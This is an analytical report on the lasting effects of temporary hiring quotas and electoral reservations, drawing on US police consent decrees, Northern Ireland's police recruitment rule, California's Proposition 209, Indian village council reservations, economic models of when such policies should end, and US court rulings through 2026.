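Most police departments hired applicants in order of their entrance exam scores, and Black applicants passed the exams less often. In Detroit between 1967 and 1971, 44 per cent of Black applicants passed, compared with 81 per cent of White applicants. Black plaintiffs argued that the exams shut them out without predicting who would make a good officer, and judges usually agreed. McCrary (2007), in *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Quotas*, estimated that the quotas raised the Black share of newly hired officers by 14 percentage points.

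In the 2003 version of the paper, McCrary compared cities that plaintiffs had sued with cities they had not, using data on 314 large police departments. In 1970 the Black share of officers in the sued cities was 17 percentage points below the Black share of residents. By 1999 that gap had narrowed to 9 points, while in the other cities it had only gone from 10 to 9. The main weakness of this comparison is that plaintiffs chose big cities with wide gaps, which had the most room to improve. In 34 cities that started with similar gaps but were not sued, the gap narrowed almost as much until the 1990s. Either some of the improvement would have happened anyway, or those cities hired more Black officers to avoid a lawsuit. But in the sued cities the gap began to narrow only after plaintiffs filed, which suggests that the lawsuits themselves had an effect.

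Miller and Segal followed 479 state and local law enforcement agencies from 1973 to 2005, including 67 where such plans ended during that time, after 14 years on average. While a plan was in force, the Black share of officers grew by about 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the national trend. After it ended, the share changed at about the same rate as in departments that nobody had sued. Fifteen years after a plan ended, the share was more than 4 points lower than in departments whose plans continued, and more than 7 points lower among lieutenants, captains and other senior officers.

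When plans ended, the Black share of full-time staff was still 3.5 points below the local population share on average, and growth in the Black share also slowed in departments with wider gaps. This is evidence against the explanation that plans ended because they had done their job and growth would have stopped anyway. Courts ended about a third of the plans early, often after White officers sued, and those departments fared no differently from the ones whose plans expired. A harder problem is that anti-discrimination law still applied to every department, so one that stopped hiring Black officers could expect to be back in court. The study therefore measures the effect of ending a quota while other legal pressure remained.

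The lasting gain was also smaller than the usual summary suggests. The published figure of 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points covers all 117 plans in the sample, 50 of which were still running in 2005. For the 67 that ended, Miller and Segal's 2008 version estimates a gain at the end date of 2.3 points for all full-time staff and 3.2 for senior officers. Women's share rose a great deal in departments with a plan, but almost as much in those without one.

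Averages can hide departments that became less diverse. In Massachusetts, a decree from the 1970s covered more than 100 cities and towns, each of which could apply for release once its police force resembled its population. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *New Report on Police Diversity* (2024) summarises a study by the consultancy Brattle, which found that diversity declined in Fall River and Lynn in the decade after their release but increased in Brookline. Lawyers for Civil Rights represents the officers of colour in the case, and Brattle worked for free. The release rule also makes some decline likely. In a force of 200, two officers are one percentage point, so diversity would tend to fall in a town that qualified in an unusually good year, even if its hiring had not changed. GBH's *Police departments rethink hiring practices after statewide federal consent decree expires* (2025) reports that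 the last police departments left the decree when it expired at the end of 2024.

### Why staff shares hide changes in hiring

Few police officers leave in any year. If a fraction q of the force leaves, departments replace them one for one, and Black and White officers leave at the same rate, the Black share of staff after t years is

y = π + (y₀ − π)(1 − q)^t

where y₀ is the starting share and π is the Black share of recruits. McCrary checked this relationship against Chicago's personnel records. About 4 per cent of officers left each year. Between 1974 and 1997, 32 per cent of recruits were Black, twice the Black share of the force at the start. The formula predicts that the staff share would rise by 9.8 points over those 23 years, and it rose by 8.8.

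Because staff turnover is slow, the makeup of a workforce also changes slowly after a quota ends. In a hypothetical force of 1,000 officers, 10 per cent are Black and 40 officers leave each year. Requiring a fifth of recruits to be Black for 14 years would raise the Black share of the force to 14.4 per cent. The table shows how that share could change after the quota ends.

| Recruits after the quota | Black share of staff after 5 years | After 10 years |
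|---|---|---|
| 20% Black, as under the quota | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 14.4% Black, matching the staff | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 10% Black, as before the quota | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| 10% Black, and only officers hired before the quota leave | 14.4% | 14.4% |

In the last row, hiring has reverted completely but the staff share has not changed, because the officers who retire come from the old, mostly White intake. Miller and Segal recognised this possibility and looked separately at growing departments, where a return to the old hiring should dilute the Black share even if few Black officers retire. They again found no decline relative to departments that had not been sued. This is useful evidence, but the test is not very sensitive. If the force in the last row grew by 2 per cent a year, its Black share would fall by only 0.8 points in ten years, less than the margin of error on the original gain.

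If the Black share of officers stopped growing, hiring must also have changed considerably. By Miller and Segal's approximation, a gain of 0.4 percentage points a year requires about ten extra Black recruits in every hundred, so departments must have stopped hiring most of those extra recruits when the growth stopped. They preserved the earlier gains by keeping the officers hired under the plans, not by continuing to hire in the same way. Their later recruits roughly matched the racial mix of their existing staff.

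### Northern Ireland's one-for-one rule

Recruitment figures from Northern Ireland show the difference directly. In 1999, 8.3 per cent of its police officers were Catholic. From 2001, the new Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) had to recruit one Catholic for every Protestant. The rule ended in 2011, when Catholics made up nearly 30 per cent of officers, according to FactCheckNI's *Are one in five PSNI new constables Catholic?*

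The Catholic share of recruits then fell from half to about a fifth in 2013 to 2015. It was 21.6 per cent of the 1,377 recruits from 2020 to 2025, according to the PSNI (2025). The Irish News' *PSNI Catholic recruitment falls to new low* put the most recent yearly figure at 17 per cent. Yet the Catholic share of all officers rose after the rule ended, to 32.1 per cent in May 2025, presumably because most of those retiring had joined the old, overwhelmingly Protestant force. Anyone looking only at the staff figures would have thought the gains were still growing. PSNI's *Workforce composition statistics* (2026) puts the share at 31.2 per cent in April 2026, which may be the beginning of a decline.

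SDLP's *McGrath* (2026), a statement from a nationalist party, cites a Policing Board projection that the Catholic share of officers will drop to 23 per cent within ten years. At the recent pace of recruitment, however, a little over a third of the force would be new in ten years, and if 17 per cent of recruits were Catholic, the share would fall to about 26 per cent. It would reach 23 per cent only if Catholic officers left faster than others, which is plausible once the recruits of 2001 start to retire, or if Catholic recruitment fell further.

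The rule ended for the whole service on one date, so there is no comparison group to help separate its effect from other influences. Hennessy's *Catholic representation in PSNI stalls below 30%, MPs warn of further decline* reports that a parliamentary inquiry blamed threats from dissident republicans, which make some officers hide their job even from relatives. Budget cuts also led the service to slow and pause recruitment, according to PSNI's *Written evidence submitted by Police Service of Northern Ireland*. Catholics made up only 27 per cent of applicants in the latest recruitment drive, so much of the problem lies in who applies. In the models of Coate and Loury and of Komiyama and Noda, a temporary rule works by changing employers' beliefs, which would do little to help a police service recruit people who are afraid to join.

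### California's Proposition 209

In 1996, Californian voters approved Proposition 209, which ended state affirmative action in public employment, government contracting and education from the following year. Myers (2007), in *A Cure for Discrimination?*, used it to test the claim that such programmes can stop once they have changed employers' attitudes. She calculated a triple difference from a national household survey, which is the change in California's employment gap between White men and other groups minus the change in the same gap in other states. This method removes the effects of any recession that hit all Californians equally and of any national change in women's work.

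Employment among women and minorities fell sharply. The blog post *Article of the Day* (2008) reproduces some of Myers's estimates, in which relative employment fell by 2.8 percentage points between 1995 and 1999, by 1.8 between 1995 and 2000, and by 2.2 between 1995 and 2001. Almost all of the fall came from people who left the labour force, and unemployment hardly rose.

Taken at face value, this is the clearest decline in any of the employment cases, but the estimate looks too large to be an effect on public hiring alone. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people in these groups had jobs, and ten of the 60 worked for public bodies or their contractors. If a tenth of those ten workers left each year, and employers replaced none of them with women or minorities, the loss after two years would be 1.9 jobs per 100 people. Myers's estimate for 1999, about two years after the measure took effect,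 is 2.8 per 100. Lost contracts could have eliminated some jobs more quickly, and some people may have stopped looking for work because they expected rejection. Something peculiar to California in those years, such as its technology boom or changes in its immigrant population, may also account for part of the result. A triple difference cannot remove the effect of a California-only change that affected women and minorities differently from White men.

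Opponents of preferences reject the finding of harm. The National Association of Scholars' *The Effects of Proposition 209 on California* calls predictions of worse job prospects "utterly unfounded". It cites the construction industry, arguing that many of the minority- and women-owned firms that closed after the change had never been competitive. This is weak evidence about employment rates across the state.

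It is also unclear how much affirmative action the measure actually ended. City Journal's *Elites to Anti-Affirmative-Action Voters*, an opinion article, accuses public bodies of passive resistance, citing San Jose, which renamed its affirmative action office the "Office of Equality Assurance". Federal contractors in California also remained under Executive Order 11246. Both would reduce the measure's effect, making Myers's large estimate harder to explain. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the staff and recruits of California's public agencies with those of similar agencies elsewhere, as Miller and Segal did for police.

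### Reserved seats on Indian councils

India comes closest to an experiment in removing a quota. Since 1992 its constitution has reserved at least a third of village council presidencies for women, and many states have raised this to half. The reserved seats change from one election to the next. Where a lottery chooses them, researchers can compare currently open seats that were reserved at the previous election with currently open seats that were not.

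Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, compared previously reserved seats with other seats in Mumbai, where a random draw reserves seats for women for one election at a time. Women were about five times as likely to win a seat if it had been reserved at the previous election. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, put the difference at about 18 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that women won about 22 per cent of the previously reserved seats and 4 or 5 per cent of the others. The quota therefore left a large lasting gain, but women's share of the reserved seats still fell steeply from the 100 per cent they held while it applied.

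In villages the gain nearly disappears. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood followed more than 25,000 councils in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh through four elections.

| State | Reserved in, then open in | Women's wins where the seat had not been reserved | Difference if it had been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2005, 2010 | 9% | +1 point (not significant) |
| | 2010, 2015 | 9% | −2 to −3 points |
| | 2015, 2020 | 12% | 0 |
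| Uttar Pradesh | 2005, 2010 | 14% | +2 points |
| | 2010, 2015 | 16% | +1 point |
| | 2015, 2021 | 19% | +4 points |

The samples were large enough to detect effects as small as 1.7 to 4 points, so they would have detected a gain as large as Mumbai's. The main threat to the estimates is that after 2010, officials in both states tended to pass over seats that had just been reserved, so the seats open at the next election were no longer a random selection. In the few Rajasthan districts where the selection still looked random, the estimate changed from negative to a gain of 2 points, but there were too few councils to be sure of it. The largest gain, in Uttar Pradesh in 2021, is the least reliable because no district there passed the test of randomness and the previously reserved villages differed noticeably in population. Repeated reservation did not reliably increase the effect.

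A telephone survey suggests why so little of the quotas' effect lasted. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood called 500 village presidents in Rajasthan who held seats reserved for women, using the numbers the winners had given to the election authorities. Of the 377 answered calls, 9 per cent reached the elected woman, while a husband, son or other male relative answered 85 per cent. In open seats, 76 per cent of answered calls reached the president. Some of this difference must arise because fewer rural women own phones, but most of the relatives refused to hand over the call, and some said that they ran the council themselves. Women who had won open seats were almost as hard to reach, so the quota did not create the practice of male relatives acting for elected women. In Jaipur city, about 32 per cent of calls to reserved seats reached the woman, which fits the better result in Mumbai.

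Motghare (2022), in *Contemporaneous and Lasting effects of Electoral Gender Quotas*, found that villages in Jharkhand continued to elect more women as president after the reservation lapsed, so the contrast is probably not only between city and village. Quotas also work differently for different groups. Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, found that reserving seats for the scheduled castes, which Indian society long treated as untouchable, did not improve their members' chances of election once the reservation ended.

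Beliefs about female leaders can change even where few women win once the quota is withdrawn. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood summarise a study of villagers' attitudes by Beaman and co-authors (2009). After two terms with women in charge of the council, villagers were less inclined to assume that women would lead badly (statistical discrimination), but they disliked female authority as much as before (taste-based discrimination). Where a woman's husband does the job for her, villagers have no reason to change even their opinion of women's competence.

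Elections are an imperfect guide to hiring. A police recruit hired under a quota can stay for decades after it ends, while a council seat comes up for election again within a few years. Election results are therefore more comparable to figures for new recruits than to figures for all staff, which fall more slowly because people hired under the quota remain. Voters also learn from one woman at a time, whereas a large employer can compare dozens of recruits. Husbands sometimes act in place of their elected wives, which few employers would allow.

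### Growth, standstill and decline

The federal contractors in Miller's study are the only case where the targeted group's share of employees clearly kept growing after the rule ended. The table sorts outcomes for staff, recruits or seats separately, because the same case can belong in two categories.

| Direction after the end | Cases | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Federal contractors' staff; Brookline police | Staff, and possibly better screening |
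| Standstill | US police staff on average; Catholic officers in Northern Ireland until about 2025 | Staff |
| Decline, with a gain remaining | Women's seats in Mumbai and Jharkhand | Women's chances of election |
| Decline, with little or no gain remaining | Women's seats in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh; scheduled-caste seats | Little in the seats themselves |
| Decline, size of remaining gain unknown | Catholic recruits in Northern Ireland; Fall River and Lynn police; employment in California | Unclear |

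The staff hired under a quota were its most reliable lasting effect, since an employer has to do nothing to keep them. Quotas can also have a less obvious lasting effect on who stands for election. In Rajasthan's 2020 elections, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood found no sign that past reservation had brought more women forward for the open village seats. But Ideas for India's *Quota policies and career advancement* reports that local reservations may explain about half of the rise in women standing for the national parliament. Some women evidently used a reserved seat to move up, and a study of the village seats alone would miss them.

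Changes to hiring procedures are the least documented. American judges almost always made police departments change their entrance exams, usually before imposing a permanent quota. A department that kept a fairer exam would go on hiring more Black officers than it had before the lawsuit, even without a quota. Neither McCrary nor Miller and Segal tracked the exams after the court orders ended, so we don't know how much the standstill in police staffing depended on the new exams.

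## Deciding when a constraint should end

A hiring constraint can end on a particular date, when a group reaches a target share, or when the constraint no longer changes any decision. Northern Ireland ended its police recruitment rule after ten years. Massachusetts released each town from its decree once the town's police force resembled its population. Hu and Chen's rule would lapse when employers would hire the same share of each group without it. Each of these criteria can end a constraint at the wrong time.

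### A date, a target or a test

A fixed date is simple and hard to manipulate, but whoever sets it must guess how fast the market will change. In the toy equation, the group falls back to 0.2 if the rule lasts eight periods but reaches 0.8 if it lasts nine. Announcing the date can also weaken the rule before it expires. A student who begins a four-year course two years before the rule expires will look for work after it has ended. If she expects employers to return to their old habits, the rule gives her no reason to enrol.

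An employer can reach a target share while still holding one group to a lower standard. In the version of Coate and Loury's example where the constraint makes things worse, the groups' promotion rates match as soon as employers comply, so a government that had promised to end the constraint at equal rates could end it immediately. But employers would be equalizing the rates by promoting two-thirds of the group B workers who failed the test, and the share of group B workers who train would already be falling.

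A target for the makeup of the whole staff can take a very long time to reach, because few people leave in any year. In the hypothetical police force with a quota of one Black recruit in five, the Black share of the force would take 17 years to rise from 10 to 15 per cent, even though the quota changed hiring from the first day.

An employer could test whether the constraint still matters by ranking all its applicants by one standard, listing whom it would have hired without the constraint, and comparing that list with its actual hires. In the worsening case the lists would never match, because employers keep promoting workers who fail. Waiting would not help, so a government that saw this should change the policy, perhaps to the bonus for workers that Coate and Loury prefer.

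The employer draws up the imaginary list for this test, so one that wants to be rid of the rule can rank group B more generously on the list than it would in real hiring. The test can also keep a rule in place too long, because the rule may still change some decisions after a group has passed its tipping point, when the gains would continue without it. Equality on the day of the test may also be unstable, as the example by Liu and colleagues showed. A government could check whether it is stable by suspending the rule at some employers for a few years and watching whom they recruit.

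### Why the best policy stops

These ending rules don't account for the disadvantages of keeping the policy for another year. Jehiel and Leduc (2023), in *Decentralized Affirmative Action Policies*, study one disadvantage, which is that employers trust a qualification less when some people may have had help getting it.

The model has many districts, each with a main group and a disadvantaged one. In every period, a local decision-maker, such as a university, chooses whether to favour the disadvantaged group. Favouring the group makes some members' CVs overstate their true performance. The decision-maker also expects it to improve the group's later cohorts, because successful members act as role models. Each round's improvement is permanent but smaller than the one before.

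Employers see a worker's CV but cannot tell whether the worker had help, so they pay the average of the two possibilities:

wage = P × (performance if helped) + (1 − P) × (performance if not helped)

where P is the probability that a worker with that CV had help. Suppose a CV rated 70 belongs either to an unaided worker who performs at 70 or to a helped worker who performs at 60, and one in five such workers had help. The wage is 68. Among ten of these workers, two are overpaid by 8 each and eight are underpaid by 2 each, so the money cancels out. But Jehiel and Leduc assume that underpaid workers also suffer a feeling of injustice, in proportion to the shortfall. If each unit of underpayment hurts as much as losing another half a unit of pay, the ten workers lose 8 between them. This loss recurs in every round in which the policy operates.

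Suppose the first round's improvement is worth 10 to all later cohorts combined, each further improvement is worth 20% less than the one before, and every round costs 2.

| Round | Benefit of this round | Cost of this round | Total benefit minus total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2 | 25.6 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2 | 25.3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 9.4 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 2 | −0.2 |

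In this example, where each round's improvement is a fifth smaller than the last, only the first eight rounds are worthwhile. After 25 rounds, the policy has done slightly more harm than good overall. Jehiel and Leduc prove that a central planner who cares enough about the future, and gives the disadvantaged group no more weight than the main group, will always stop after a finite number of rounds. That number depends heavily on the figures assumed. In the example, it rises to eleven if each round does 1 unit of harm and falls to five if each does 4. If the improvements shrink by a tenth each time instead of a fifth, it rises to sixteen. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real programme, so the model supports ending a constraint eventually but can't be used to set the date.

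### Why local decision-makers carry on

When each university decides for itself, none ends its preference for the disadvantaged group, even after the improvements have become negligible. Employers in the model can observe the average policy across many universities but not the policy of any one. If any university dropped its preference, employers would therefore still discount its graduates' CVs, and its students from the disadvantaged group would lose the help.

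Jehiel and Leduc show that this is the only equilibrium if decision-makers give the disadvantaged group at least as much weight as employers' profits, and if either the feeling of injustice within that group is weak enough or the policy reaches enough of its members. Both results hold when they add competition for a limited number of jobs. The people who lose those jobs are spread across all districts, so a local decision-maker has no more reason to take account of them.

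Secrecy is less plausible for the constraints that governments impose on hiring. Court orders against police departments and Northern Ireland's one-for-one rule were public. The model fits universities better, or companies that quietly favour some junior staff for promotion, an application that Jehiel and Leduc suggest. In their model, the problem disappears if employers know each worker's group and the policy helps every member of the disadvantaged group equally. Employers can then correct for the policy exactly, nobody is underpaid, and local decisions are as good as the planner's. Publishing each institution's policy would presumably help too, since an institution that stopped could then regain employers' trust.

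The evidence for stigma is stronger than the evidence for the cost in the model. Jehiel and Leduc cite psychological studies in which people think less of those who may have benefited from affirmative action. *A Hidden Cost of Affirmative Action* reports an experiment in which employers were less willing to hire women who had qualified under such a policy. But when both groups count equally, the case for ending the constraint depends on how much underpaid workers resent being underpaid, which none of this work measures.

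The constant cost is also a doubtful assumption for a hiring constraint. The model's policy gives CVs the same lift however small the gap between the groups is, like a fixed bonus on a test score. Statistical parity, however, requires less help as the gap closes, and none once the groups are equally qualified. If the cost also started at 2 and shrank by a fifth each round, the benefit would exceed it in every round. In a patronizing equilibrium, by contrast, the cost continues after improvement has stopped, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

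### The case against ending early

Jehiel and Leduc assume that every improvement lasts after the policy ends, and acknowledge that this is debatable. They assume it to make the case for affirmative action as strong as possible, but it also makes ending the policy look safe.

Suppose the improvements last only if the policy runs for ten rounds, because the group reaches its tipping point in the tenth. Stopping after eight rounds costs 16 and brings no benefit to later cohorts, while stopping after ten costs 20 and secures improvements worth about 45. The ninth and tenth rounds look wasteful when judged individually, but without them the gains from the first eight would be lost.

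If there is no tipping point, running the policy for two rounds too many loses only about 1 in this example, and stopping two rounds early loses about 0.7. A government that suspects a tipping point but does not know where it is therefore has good reason to continue for a while, provided the disadvantaged group's qualifications are still improving. A rise in the group's employment alone is not enough, because employment could also rise in a patronizing equilibrium.

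Evidence from real employers partly supports continuing a constraint. American police departments whose plans ended mostly kept their gains but stopped making further ones. In the laboratory, however, Dianat and colleagues found that hiring of the disadvantaged group fell back once the subsidy stopped.

### What American courts have required

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, but the Supreme Court has allowed limited affirmative action under it. According to Dale's *Affirmative Action Revisited* (2004), the Court requires preferences to be flexible, temporary and narrowly tailored.

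*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) concerned a Louisiana aluminium plant where less than 2 per cent of craft workers were Black, compared with about 39 per cent of the local workforce. The company reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers until the two shares were roughly equal. The Supreme Court upheld the plan, partly because it was temporary, although it had no fixed end date.

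An affirmative action plan can meet the requirement to be temporary without having an end date. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a Californian county agency had promoted a woman over a man with a slightly higher interview score. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The US Supreme Court accepted the agency's plan, which had no end date, because the agency aimed to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one, and had not reserved a fixed number of jobs. The Court added that an employer that did reserve jobs might need to promise explicitly to end its plan.

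A judge's order against the Alabama state police, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Paradise* (1987), had a more inventive end condition. Half of promotions to a rank had to go to qualified Black officers until the rank was 25 per cent Black or the department had a promotion procedure that did not disadvantage Black officers. The department promoted eight Black and eight White officers, then proposed new procedures for two ranks, and the judge suspended the quota there. The order thus gave the employer a reason to fix its selection method, which could remain in use after the quota ended. Courts supervising formerly segregated schools also considered the causes of inequality. According to Dale, they could withdraw once a district had complied in good faith for a reasonable time and had removed the remaining effects of segregation as far as practicable.

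### From the 25-year expectation to 2026

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed the University of Michigan's law school to consider race in admissions, but held that such policies must be limited in time. It suggested expiry dates and regular reviews. The Court expected preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. It noted that 25 years had passed since it first approved the use of race in admissions, and that minority applicants' grades and test scores had improved in that time, but it did not use a model of how quickly gaps close.

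The Court ended the policy after 20 years in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because their programmes had no logical end point. It held that regular reviews could not make up for this, and that promising to stop at a certain racial mix would itself be unlawful racial balancing. By contrast, a target share had helped to save the plan in *Weber*.

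The 2023 ruling concerned the Constitution and the law on federally funded programmes, and did not interpret Title VII. The law firm Venable (2026) noted in January that the Supreme Court had not extended the ruling's reasoning to employment claims under Title VII. Public employers are more exposed than private ones because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds them directly.

The government has since withdrawn its support for voluntary plans. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the affirmative action regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unlawful. The EEOC (2026) then rescinded its 1979 guidelines. *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand, as the law firm Littler points out, but employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Venable's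 *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) adds that the defence may still cover actions taken before the change. As of late 2026, an employer can still lawfully adopt a temporary plan like the one in *Weber*, but at greater legal risk than before.

A case against Minnesota could change this. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) challenges a state law that makes public agencies set hiring goals wherever a group's share of a job category falls below its share of the qualified workforce. At one department, managers need approval before they offer such a job to anyone outside the underrepresented groups. The comparison is repeated for each category, so a goal can lapse and return, but the scheme itself has no end. The Department of Justice argues that the Supreme Court misread Title VII in *Weber* and *Johnson*, and that the scheme fails even the tests set in those cases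 because Minnesota identifies no past discrimination. The case is before a three-judge court, and either side could appeal the decision directly to the Supreme Court. In September the Department of Justice asked to amend its complaint, which Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) describes as a retreat.

It may also become harder to tell when any target has been met. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026) reports that in July the commission proposed to abolish the annual staffing reports that Miller relied on.

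### The UN convention on women's rights

The 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, which the United States has signed but not ratified, permits "temporary special measures" to speed up equality between women and men. Governments must end these measures once women and men have equal opportunities and treatment, and the measures must not lead to "unequal or separate standards". Under that wording, equal numbers of women and men would not be enough if employers still held women to a lower standard.

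In 2004, the committee that monitors the convention advised that a measure should end once its results have been sustained for a period, not on a date fixed in advance. This guards against stopping after one unusually good year, but results sustained under a quota do not show what employers will do without it.

### Do temporary measures end?

Jehiel and Leduc begin by observing that policies meant to be temporary often remain in place decades later, but they do not count how many have. India's 1950 constitution, for example, reserved seats in parliament and the state assemblies for the scheduled castes and tribes for ten years, and parliament has extended the reservation every decade since, most recently to 2030. Malaysia planned its New Economic Policy to run until 1990, but later governments kept many of its ethnic preferences.

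Many American police plans did end. Those in Miller and Segal's sample that had ended by 2005 lasted 14 years on average, which understates the typical length because it leaves out the plans still running then. The Massachusetts decree lasted about half a century, although many towns left it earlier. Northern Ireland's rule ended on schedule, with the Catholic share of officers close to the government's target of 30 per cent. Parliament had to renew that rule every few years to keep it in force, whereas Executive Order 11246 had no expiry date and lasted until a president revoked it. These cases are too few and too varied to show that expiry dates work, and India's parliament has renewed its measure each time it was due to expire.

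Officially ending a constraint may not stop the practice. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it had found that Duke University's law school continued to favour Black and Hispanic applicants after the 2023 ruling. According to Gibson Dunn, the department says the school invited essays about diversity and had reviewers tag the answers. If this accusation, which is not a court judgment, is correct, the school acted as Jehiel and Leduc's model predicts a local decision-maker will when outsiders cannot see its policy.
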